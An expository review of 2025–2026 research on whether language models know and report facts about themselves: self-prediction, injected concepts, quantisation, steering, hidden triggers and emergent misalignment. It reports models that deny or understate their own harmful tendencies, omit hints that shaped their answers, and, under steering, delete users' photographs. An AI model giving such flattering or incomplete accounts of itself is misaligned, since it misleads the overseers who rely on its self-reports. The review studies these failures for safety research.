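A generic answer would do well if all the models behaved alike, and a model with perfect self-knowledge could do no better. To estimate how much room there was for individual knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar calculated

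individual share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

where r_pool is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the individual share is about 0.56.

Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so the individual share was only about 0.04 for knowledge questions, and failing to beat a generic answer there shows very little. The share was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules, but the models saw only the start of a long interaction, and their errors may come from failing to forecast the rest. The demographic test avoids both problems because it had an individual share of 0.76 and needs only one reply per case. Even there, the questions about "you" and about AI in general both scored 0.26.

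The models' answers about AI in general did not fit their own behaviour much better than other models' behaviour. This suggests that they were not using themselves as the example, which would have put self-knowledge into the generic answers and hidden it from the comparison. It also made no difference when the researchers removed "you" from the description of the situation and left it only in the final question.

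The results don't rule out a little self-knowledge. After controlling for the other models' average behaviour, the item-based answers about "you" still correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). This correlation could reflect self-knowledge or a way of reading the items that the other models' behaviour doesn't capture. The larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the interval for the difference was wide.

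Other researchers have found signs that models know something specific to themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help outsiders predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families do, even when those models are stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a stricter comparison by training two small models on the same data about one of them. That model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model predicted it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier results of both kinds. It concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they can draw on their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't require awareness of their own processing.

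Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation that could reconcile these findings. While a model reads a prompt, its activations may already encode something about its coming reply, which a suitable read-out could report. The weights also produce the model's tendency to give in, but how often it does so across hundreds of conversations may not be encoded in the activations during any single one. A model could then explain one answer quite well but describe its habits only in generic terms. Blandfort and Pawar have not tested this by examining a model's internals.

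### The flattering bias

Asking about "you" changed the predictions without making them more accurate. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they were not simply giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs a planned replication.

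More explicit questions could make the denials stronger. In the test where wrong answers earned more points, a Gemini model first predicted that it would choose such answers 75% of the time. When the question stated what the researchers were measuring, the model's prediction fell to zero.

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models were withholding accurate information about their harmful behaviour, using a method from surveys on sensitive topics. They gave six models lists of behaviours and asked only how many of the items on each list the model would do. Comparing the answers for lists with and without a harmful behaviour gives an estimate of its rate without the model having to report it directly. These estimates had no correlation with the models' behaviour (0.00). Some phrasings produced useful answers from one model but failed with others, so withholding may explain individual cases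 but not the general result.

A model's statement that it "would never do that" is weak evidence about what it will do. Asking the same model what AI agents in general would do predicts its behaviour about as well, and the answers are less favourably biased.

### A description that changes its subject

A developer could try to correct generic self-descriptions by training a model on a record of its own behaviour. But this training may change the behaviour, so that the record is out of date by the time the model has learned it.

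Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models in this way with LoRA adapters. They asked yes-or-no questions about behaviours and measured how much more often each model endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". After the models learned to predict how often they answered "yes", the researchers tested them on new kinds of questions.

All four models became better at predicting themselves, but their new predictions can be scored against either the old record or the fine-tuned model's current behaviour. Gemma 4 31B, whose behaviour barely changed, scored almost the same on both (0.94 against the old record and 0.95 against current behaviour). Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.95 and 0.85, so it described its earlier self better than its current self. Llama 3.3 70B changed most and scored 0.74 and 0.93, so its description fitted its new behaviour better than the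 record it had learned from. Blandfort and Pawar single out Llama as a model that partly describes what it used to be, but on these figures Qwen is the better example.

Researchers therefore have to measure behaviour again after training. If they compare the models' self-descriptions only with behaviour recorded before the training, they will overestimate Qwen's self-knowledge and underestimate Llama's.

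### Mismatches in both directions

The 2026 preprint *Bidirectional Dissociation Between Self-Report and Behavior in AI Status Sensitivity* examines whether models answer differently when a prompt attributes a request to another AI, such as GPT-4-Turbo or Mistral-7B. Five small models received six prompts, each with five attributions. A program converted every reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far that list was from the list for a reply to the same prompt without attribution.

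The models were also asked whether the source of a prompt affected their replies and whether they were competitive with other AI models. The preprint counts all ten answers as failures, but for different reasons. Llama 3.2 said it treated sources differently because they vary in formality and tone, which the preprint classes as the wrong mechanism. Another model, quantumaegis-v1, said it did not treat them differently, although its replies had changed.

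These opposite errors are not a double dissociation, because the models' self-reports were wrong in every case and so never improved while use of self-knowledge got worse. The preprint also does not measure use. Replies that shift with the requester's status show only that a model has a disposition. Using knowledge of that disposition would require some other behaviour, such as asking for an essay's source to be hidden before grading it.

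The measurements also leave doubt about the disposition. The supplement to *Bidirectional Dissociation Between Self-Report and Behavior in AI Status Sensitivity* uses 0.12 as the threshold for an effect. But replies without any attribution varied by 0.07 to 0.36, so if those figures are on the same scale, ordinary variation could produce many of the apparent effects. Each session also compared all five attributions with a single baseline reply. If that reply was unusual, all five distances would be too large, yet the original significance tests treated them as independent.

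The question about sources was also ambiguous. One model's written reasoning shows that it took "source" to mean books or articles, so it answered a different question than the researchers intended. A more direct question would be "Would your answer change if this request came from GPT-4-Turbo?"

### What would count as knowledge that is stated and not used

A study first has to show that the gap between what a model says and what it does isn't produced by how the study reads or collects the answers. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), 26.4% of one model's actions were counted as contradicting its conclusions when a program searched for those conclusions in ordinary text. The figure fell to 0.7% when the agent had to mark its decision with a tag. The answer options a study offers can also change the result. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that 24 models stated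 with the choices they made. Letting the models give neutral answers about their values made the match much closer, but letting them stay neutral in the choices eliminated or reversed it.

A self-report must vary with the fact it describes. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every agent expressed strong commitment to the rules in every run, so the reported gap between saying and doing (2.9% to 6.2%, depending on the model) is just the rate at which the agents broke the rules.

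The report must also be specific to the model. It should predict that model's behaviour better than the model's answers about AI in general do, and better than it predicts other models' behaviour. The model should produce the report without its past behaviour in the prompt. It makes sense to test whether the model uses the stated fact, in a decision whose best option depends on it, only after the report meets these conditions.

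The sycophancy test could become such an experiment. Suppose a user challenges a model's correct answers in ten subjects, and the model may lock its first answers in three of them so that it can't change them later. It should choose the three subjects in which it gives in most often. If its self-report identified those subjects better than the generic controls did, but it chose locks no better than chance, it would have stated something about itself without using it. The researchers would also need to check that the model chose correctly when the prompt listed how often it gives in on each subject, because otherwise it might not have understood what the locks were for.

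## Self-facts that a model carries or acts on but does not report

A model that misjudges how often it gives in to users may have no information about this tendency. In other cases, researchers can show that a model has information about itself that it does not report. Some of this information is encoded in the model but does not affect what it says or does. Other information guides its behaviour, much as a patient who denies that one arm is paralysed may still lift a tray with the good hand under the middle.

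Researchers can't tell from a probe whether a model acts on a fact about itself or only carries it. To find out, they have to change the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. A change in behaviour counts as use only if it suits the task.

### A quantised model

Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, which can take 65,536 values. Quantisation saves memory by rounding the weights to fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits only 16, so a 4-bit model may give worse answers. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest permitted value. Others, such as GPTQ, also adjust the weights not yet rounded to compensate for rounding errors.

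In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested whether models can tell that they have been quantised. They quantised four open-weight models to 8 and 4 bits and asked every version, including the 16-bit originals, whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantised and how many bits its weights had. They used 240 variants of the questions, with the answer options in different orders. The 8-bit models answered much as the 16-bit models did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B said more often that it was quantised, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B barely changed. The results also varied so much between quantisation methods that the researchers attribute the shifts to general damage. Showing the models text they had written did not consistently help, although watching a video of themselves can restore awareness in some patients with anosognosia.

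The text of the answers contained little information about the precision that produced them. The researchers collected answers to 3,000 questions at each precision, fed them to the 16-bit model, and trained a probe on its activations to identify which precision had produced each answer. The probe was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers then gave identical prompts to all three versions and trained probes on each version's own activations. At the last token of the prompt, probe accuracy was at chance before the first quantised layer and almost perfect immediately after it. Accuracy fell in the last third of the layers but stayed above 80%.

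That near-perfect score is not very surprising, because quantisation changes the same weights in the same way for every prompt and so leaves a consistent mark on the activations. The probe also had an advantage over the models because it was trained on labelled examples of all three precisions, while a quantised model runs at only one and has no examples of the others for comparison.

The study therefore shows that the models encode their precision but don't report it. It doesn't test whether they use this information. Quantisation makes their answers worse, but that is only a disposition and doesn't require using the information. A 4-bit model would be using it if it requested a calculator for sums that its 16-bit version does unaided.

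Izawa and colleagues then trained a single LoRA adapter on all three versions of a model. The prompts were identical, so the adapter could get the right answer only from the activations. It passed 90% accuracy within about 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, including on 20 question templates it had not seen. But when they attached it to models quantised by other methods, all the 8-bit models answered "16-bit". Accuracy dropped sharply even when they kept the same method and changed only its group size, the number of weights that share one rounding scale. Training on two methods did not make the adapter work on a third. When asked whether they were quantised or abnormal, models with the adapter said yes more often at every precision, including 16 bits.

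The adapter had learned to label particular patterns in the activations, but had not learned anything general about being quantised. Its success shows that training can create a way to read out this self-fact, but not that the original models already had one.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Even an untrained network can encode a fact that a probe recovers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the language model OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. They repeated this on checkpoints saved during the model's training.

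| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, before training | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was nearly perfect long before the model could answer, and it beat chance even on an untrained network. The gap between the probe and the model's answers also depended on the layer where the researchers added the vector. When they added it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model named the right sentence only 37.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A single failed test therefore doesn't show that a model can't report something.

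A study can also miss a report if it checks only one kind of answer. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their combined answers separated real alterations from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance (0.5). In the two models where he calibrated the strength of the alterations, probes detected them with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence in that answer was lower after a real alteration than after a sham one (AUROC 0.647). A confidence rating counts as a report, so the model did report some information about the alteration. The report may have been indirect, though, since anything that disrupts a model's processing could lower its confidence.

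### Concept injection

Researchers rarely know what state a model is in, so they can't easily check what it says about that state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic solved this problem by creating the state himself. He subtracted a model's activations on ordinary text from its activations on text in capital letters to get a vector for capitals. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added the vector to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought, which seemed related to loudness or shouting.

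When Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models he tested never falsely claimed to detect one. These figures are for models from 2025 and earlier and may not hold for current ones.

Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a model's report of its own state introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state. That dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state from text it has already written doesn't qualify. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, instead of just being pushed to say a particular word. Injection gives good evidence for the first two conditions. The third also has support, because models often reported the injection before they had written anything that could reveal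 it. Lindsey says he did not show the fourth directly.

A simpler explanation is that injection makes a model answer yes to any question. This is a serious problem in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, injection raised the probability of "yes" almost identically for the question about injected thoughts and for a factual question whose correct answer was no (correlation 0.999). Rubin and colleagues avoided this bias by asking which sentence they had altered.

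Lederman and Mahowald (2026) checked for it in two much larger open-weight models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Detection rates ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% in Qwen and from 4.3% to 31.7% in Llama, depending on the layer. Neither model falsely reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so false-positive rates of up to about 10% and 6% remain possible. With one injection setting, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate was higher than either figure, so a general tendency to say yes explains some of the effect but probably not all.

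### Detecting without identifying

The models Lederman and Mahowald tested often detected that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses were mostly ordinary, concrete, pleasant words unrelated to the injected concept. If the models had partial access to that concept, they should sometimes make related guesses, such as "mountain" or "fire" for "volcanoes".

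Three further experiments suggest that detecting and identifying are separate processes:

- When the researchers made the model say the concept word before the question, correct identification rose more than detection did.
- When they stopped the injection just before Qwen's answer, it detected injections about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was at a later layer.
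- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its answers, while right ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

The natural reading is that the model first detects something odd and then guesses what it is. The injected vector, if it is still active, gradually pushes the guess towards the right word. Lindsey had also proposed that an anomaly-detection mechanism might be responsible. Such a mechanism must have developed for some other purpose, since nobody injected concepts during training. Singh and colleagues point out that it could also respond to an irregularity without representing the model's own state.

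This pattern is nearly the reverse of blindsight. D.B., a patient with blindsight, denied seeing a light but pointed close to where it had been, whereas these models correctly say that something happened but are wrong about what it was.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer parallel in Gemma 3 27B. In one set of trials, the model reported 39.5% of injections. When the researchers began its answer with a claim to have detected a thought about something, it completed the sentence with the right concept 57.7% of the time. So it could name some concepts whose injection it would have denied, much as D.B. could locate lights he said he hadn't seen.

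Even this parallel is weak. Adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely in almost any text, so a correct completion may show only that the vector works. D.B., by contrast, had to locate a light that did not directly control his arm. He had also lost a reporting ability that people normally have, whereas a model may never have had one.

### A default answer of no

Macar and colleagues traced how an injection changes Gemma 3 27B's answer. Features in the model's later layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "no". An injection activates many features in earlier layers, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance, and together these suppress the gates. If the gates are suppressed enough, the model says yes. When the researchers reset the gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The rate at which the model completed the sentence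 with the right concept fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%.

This arrangement comes mostly from training after pretraining. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, fine-tuning on example answers did not help. False claims fell to almost nothing only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

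The same later training also makes models too reluctant to report. Chatbots learn to refuse harmful requests, and in many models a single direction in the activations largely controls whether they refuse. Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma and injected concepts at a lower strength:

| | Gemma 3 27B | With the refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detects an injection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
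| Detects it and names the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Claims an injection when there is none | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The gates still worked after the removal, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism. But refusal training evidently suppressed many reports the model could have made. The researchers suggest that this training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. Detection also rose when they fine-tuned models to prefer answers that affirm such states, which fits this explanation.

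For trials where their models denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald estimated how likely the model would be to say yes if it had to answer from a middle layer. The ratio of yes to no was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but it fell in the last layers. Injection lowered the ratio for unrelated questions whose answer was no, so the effect was not a general pull towards yes. The model therefore encoded the injection and did much of the processing needed to report it, but did not report it.

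Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found a similar separation in three smaller models. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt and asked for the position, or "none". One group of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) affected whether the model named any position, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it named. Resetting the first group could make the model answer "none" even while the later heads still carried the location. Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention heads mattered little in Gemma 3 27B, though the tasks and models differed. Zou and colleagues also chose the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately, so the separation may be less clear for other concepts.

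### A state that changes choices

None of these experiments shows an unreported state that guides behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) comes closer to showing one. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had earlier found a direction in open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. When they added this direction to the activations of fine-tuned models, the models often chose a button described as deleting a user's photographs or the model's own weights. Ferrara asked whether a model can report being in this state.

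He added the direction while models did neutral tasks, then asked them to choose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. As a control, the same model read its own altered reply and answered with no vector present, which measured how much could be inferred from the text alone. The tests covered three configurations of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, three wordings and four strengths. In 35 of the 36 conditions, the models never named pain. In the remaining condition, the model named it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 trials with a vector present.

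A probe on the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when only the altered text was available. The state also affected choices. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs 80% to 83% of the time with the pain direction and 16% to 29% of the time with the sadness direction. The questionnaire asked about the same difference between pain and sadness that changed these choices, so the direct and indirect measures tested the same distinction.

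Leaving the vector on while the model answered made little difference at the strength used in the original work. Under this condition, Llama-3.1-8B reported no change 93.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 78.1% and Qwen2.5-32B 100%. At a much higher strength, Llama named pain 37.8% of the time. But it also identified pain 38.3% of the time in a neutral passage that it treated as someone else's, so the vector was affecting its judgements about emotion in general.

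The word "pain" may be the wrong label. When Llama completed sentences about how it felt, the direction made it write words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", and never a word for physical pain. A model in that state could be right to reject the word "pain" and still be wrong to say that nothing had changed.

Whether this counts as use is more doubtful. The vector changed what the model chose, but deleting photographs isn't an obviously suitable response to being in pain, and a vector that makes text self-critical might also push a model directly towards harmful options. A better test would offer a choice whose best option depends on the model's state. For example, a model could be told to postpone a delicate task only if its processing was disturbed. If it postponed the task with the vector applied but still said that nothing had changed, it would be using a self-fact that it did not report.

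### Resisting a disturbance

Some models appear to do something like this unprompted. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to calculate probabilities, while pushing their activations towards an unrelated topic. When pushed towards human body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began an answer about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, mostly on topic, although the push was still active.

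When its activations were steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, a behavior called Endogenous Steering Resistance. Four smaller models did so in under 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The model seems to act on information about its own disturbed activations, but it could instead be reacting to nonsense in the text it has already written.

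To distinguish the two, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering in the matched comparison. The visible text was therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering made one less likely. Restarting in response to that text isn't introspection under Lindsey's third condition, because the information passes through the model's output.

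What happens after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers kept the steering on and scored how relevant the continuation was:

| What came before the continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of the same length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after it had corrected itself | 54.5 |

Having on-topic text to continue explains a little under half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may explain some of the rest, if it keeps a model on topic better than ordinary text does. Or the model may use information about the disturbance to counteract it, which would be the first clear case here of use without report. Turning off 26 internal features linked to self-correction reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, while turning off random features did not. But the self-correction features also respond to off-topic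 content, so the result doesn't show whether the model relies on its text or on information about the disturbance.

The words "wait, that's not right" are not evidence of awareness by themselves. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, the model restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

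A model can also fail to report what caused its answer. Researchers test this by asking a question with and without a misleading cue, finding the answers that change, and checking whether the model's explanation mentions the cue. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes two such studies. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer always came first, and found that the models favoured the first option. Later, Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer in the prompt. Models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

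Models sometimes change their answers when asked the same question twice, so the hint does not cause every changed answer. Suppose a hint points to a wrong option, and 40 of 100 answers switch to that option. If 10 would have switched anyway, the hint caused about 30 of the changes. A model that mentions the hint in 12 explanations has then acknowledged its influence about 40% of the time (12 of 30), not 30% (12 of 40).

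These studies show that information guides a model's behaviour, but that information is the hint. The self-fact is that the hint changed the answer, and a model can follow a hint without representing that it did so. A model that doesn't mention the hint may therefore not be hiding anything. To show that the model encodes the self-fact, researchers could train a probe to separate answers that a hint changed from answers the model would have given anyway, then test the probe on a new kind of hint. To show that the model uses the self-fact, they could let it send some answers for review and see whether it picks the ones that hints had changed.

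People make the same mistake. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people were wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. In one, shoppers judged garments laid out in a row and chose the one on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they chose based on the quality of the fabric and denied that position had influenced them.

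In another experiment, participants learned lists of words and then answered questions that some of the words might influence. Both the participants and outsiders guessed which words had influenced the participants' answers. The outsiders' guesses closely matched the participants' guesses but not the real influences. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves with the same general theories they would apply to anyone else.

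In another, similar study that the survey describes, language models judged their own linguistic knowledge, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own sentence probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. A model's probabilities determine every word it writes, yet its judgements showed no special knowledge of them.

### Three explanations of silence

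A model that encodes a fact and doesn't report it may have no read-out for that fact, may have a trained habit of denial, or may have misunderstood the question. (Researchers sometimes create the habit on purpose, by training a model not to confess.) The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should make the model report the fact | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| No read-out | Training that builds one | Removing the denial, or a clearer question |
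| Trained denial | Removing the denial | A clearer question, unless it also gets round the denial |
| Misunderstood question | A clearer question, with the same weights | Removing the denial |

In every case, correct reports have to rise more than false ones. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection of injections by 53 percentage points and false claims by about 7, so denial explains much of its failure to report them. Ferrara ran a similar test with the pain direction, using an adapter from the original work that trains a model to stop denying feelings. With one wording of the question, Qwen2.5-7B then reported a pattern with no emotional character in 90% to 96% of trials, including trials in which he had changed nothing. The adapter changed the model's usual answer without making it more informative.

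Training can mislead researchers because it may create the ability they are looking for. Ferrara trained an adapter that named the injected state on 100% of new tasks, but it named states outside its training in at most 6% of cases. Like the quantisation adapter, it had probably learned a few specific labels. Macar and colleagues' strongest evidence for an existing read-out avoids this problem. They trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial, with or without an injection, so the vector itself carried no information about whether a concept had been injected. Detection of new concepts rose by 74.7 points, with no false claims, so most of what the model needed for detection must already have been present before the vector was added.

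Better prompts elicit more self-reports in some cases. Macar and colleagues cite work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 0.3% of injections at first and 39.9% when the prompt explained how a model could introspect. But Ferrara's models did not report pain under any of three wordings, when he removed the option of answering "nothing", or when he let them describe themselves freely.

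Adding examples to a question is riskier. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), researchers asked three models to say how they would answer if steered towards a named emotion. When the prompt included example answers produced under steering towards a different emotion, the models' answers shifted towards that emotion. A prompt that gets a model to report a state it had not reported before may therefore just be giving it an answer to copy, so researchers should check that the report still matches the state when the examples conflict with it.

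For quantisation, the evidence favours a missing read-out over denial but doesn't rule denial out. The question about bit-width is hard to misunderstand, though a model could answer it from what people have written about similar models. The next step would be to remove the refusal direction from the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of one model and repeat the question. If the 8- and 4-bit versions then said "quantised" more often than the 16-bit version did, and this held across quantisation methods, they could already have reported the fact before the removal. If the answers of all three versions changed equally, removing the direction would have changed only what they tend to say.

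## Fine-tuned behaviours that models can describe

Models can sometimes describe how fine-tuning has changed them, though they don't report the changes quantisation makes. The risk-seeking model, for example, was fine-tuned to choose a gamble over a sure sum. The training examples never label either option as risky or require the model to say anything about itself. Yet when researchers ask about its attitude to risk in a new conversation, with no examples in the prompt, it answers "risk-seeking".

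In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* that models can describe behaviours they learned through fine-tuning, an ability they called behavioural self-awareness. Their tasks included risky bets, computer code with security flaws, and a word game. Models that learned to take risks call themselves risk-seeking and models that learned to play safe call themselves risk-averse, so the answers are not generic statements about chatbots. The answers also can't be copied from the training examples, because none of them describes the model. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-Interpretability* that two possibilities remain. The model may have some access to its new tendency, or the training that gave it the tendency may also have given it a habit of calling itself risk-seeking.

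### One direction is enough

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a model that produces such descriptions. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to a layer's weight matrix W. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

where r is the adapter's rank and α is a fixed scale. At rank 1, the lowest possible, B is a single column of numbers and A is a single row. Ax is then just one number, so the adapter can only push the output along the direction B. The text affects how hard it pushes, and whether forwards or backwards, but not the direction.

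The researchers put one such adapter on a single layer of each model. They used Gemma 2 9B for risky bets, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B for insecure code, and Gemma 2 27B for the word game, in which the model tries to make a person say a secret word without saying it itself. Then they asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that fitted the training:

| What the researchers added | Risky bets | Insecure code | Word game ("ring") | Word game ("spring") |
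|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Steering vector extracted from the adapter's effect | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The tiny adapter did about as well as the large one on risk and code, and somewhat worse on the word game. The tiny adapter's figures come from whichever layer worked best. Bozoukov and colleagues give no scores for the unmodified models, so the table doesn't show how much training raised these shares.

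The last row is the most informative. The researchers trained that vector only to make the right responses in the training examples more probable, and it adds the same shift to the activations for every question. The model still described itself accurately at least as often with the vector as with the small adapter.

### What the push contains

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer an explanation of why one vector can do this. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with a rank-64 adapter on one layer. Unlike a rank-1 adapter, it could have pushed the activations in different directions for different texts. They measured what it added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 additions lay along the same line, so the adapter had in effect learned a steering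 vector.

For a model that had learned to play safe, Wang and colleagues looked up which tokens this vector promotes most directly. The top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in other languages, along with "clarinet". They suggest that the original model already represents caution, and that many of its abilities draw on this representation. Pushing the activations towards it would be an easy way to get cautious bets, but would also change everything else that draws on it, including the model's answers to questions about itself. They call this hypothesis fuzzy, and the vectors for their other tasks had no such readable meaning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports the general picture, reporting that narrow training leaves a bias in a model's activations that is detectable even when the model is compared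 with its base model, which has had no chat training.

If the push is towards risk, the push for insecure code should be different. Bozoukov and colleagues checked this by training Qwen Coder separately on each task. The two tasks' vectors, made by the same method, had cosine similarities of 0.02, 0.00 and −0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This is weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues found low similarity even between vectors trained for the same task from different random starting points. Swapping the vectors between tasks gave more convincing evidence. The risk vectors produced matching answers about code only 18% to 22% of the time, and the code vectors produced matching answers about risk 10% to 11% of the time.

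Swapping the vectors doesn't quite support Bozoukov and colleagues' conclusion that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" instead of having one unified self-awareness. Each vector installs a habit, so even a model with a general ability to monitor its habits would need a different vector for each one.

The ability is also fragile. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models followed this rule almost perfectly on new bets, but they were worse than the original model at reporting that they had a trigger. Betley and colleagues had more success on this test. A general push towards risk could not have produced the behaviour Wang and colleagues trained, because it would have led to the wrong bets whenever the trigger was missing. Without such a push, nothing influenced the models' answers about themselves. Kutsyk and Zieliński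 (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, report that models with a hidden behaviour usually give a stock claim to be helpful and harmless when asked about themselves. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report such behaviours, likewise calls the untrained ability unreliable.

### Harmful models that rate themselves

Training on one narrow kind of bad answer can make a model harmful on many unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models describe this change in themselves and whether their descriptions change back after realignment. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) separately on 800 wrong trivia answers and on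 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then realigned the resulting models by fine-tuning them again on correct answers or secure code. Including the three originals, this made 15 models.

To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, collected ten replies to each, and kept only the reply that a GPT-4.1 judge rated most harmful. The models rated themselves in four ways. They chose between words such as "harmless" and "harmful", gave a number, used an agreement scale, and answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages over the three sizes were:

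| Most recent training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers, after wrong ones | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Secure code, after insecure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.79, so ranking the models by harmfulness gives a similar order with either measure.

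The second row of the table contains an important exception. Realignment worked well on the full-size trivia model, whose measured harmfulness fell to 0.18. The mini and nano versions must therefore still have averaged about 0.55, not far below their average of 0.67 before realignment. Yet their self-ratings can't have averaged more than about 0.21, because all three sizes together averaged 0.14. The correct trivia answers had changed the smaller models' self-ratings far more than their behaviour. A developer who checked the realignment by asking the models to rate themselves would have thought it had worked.

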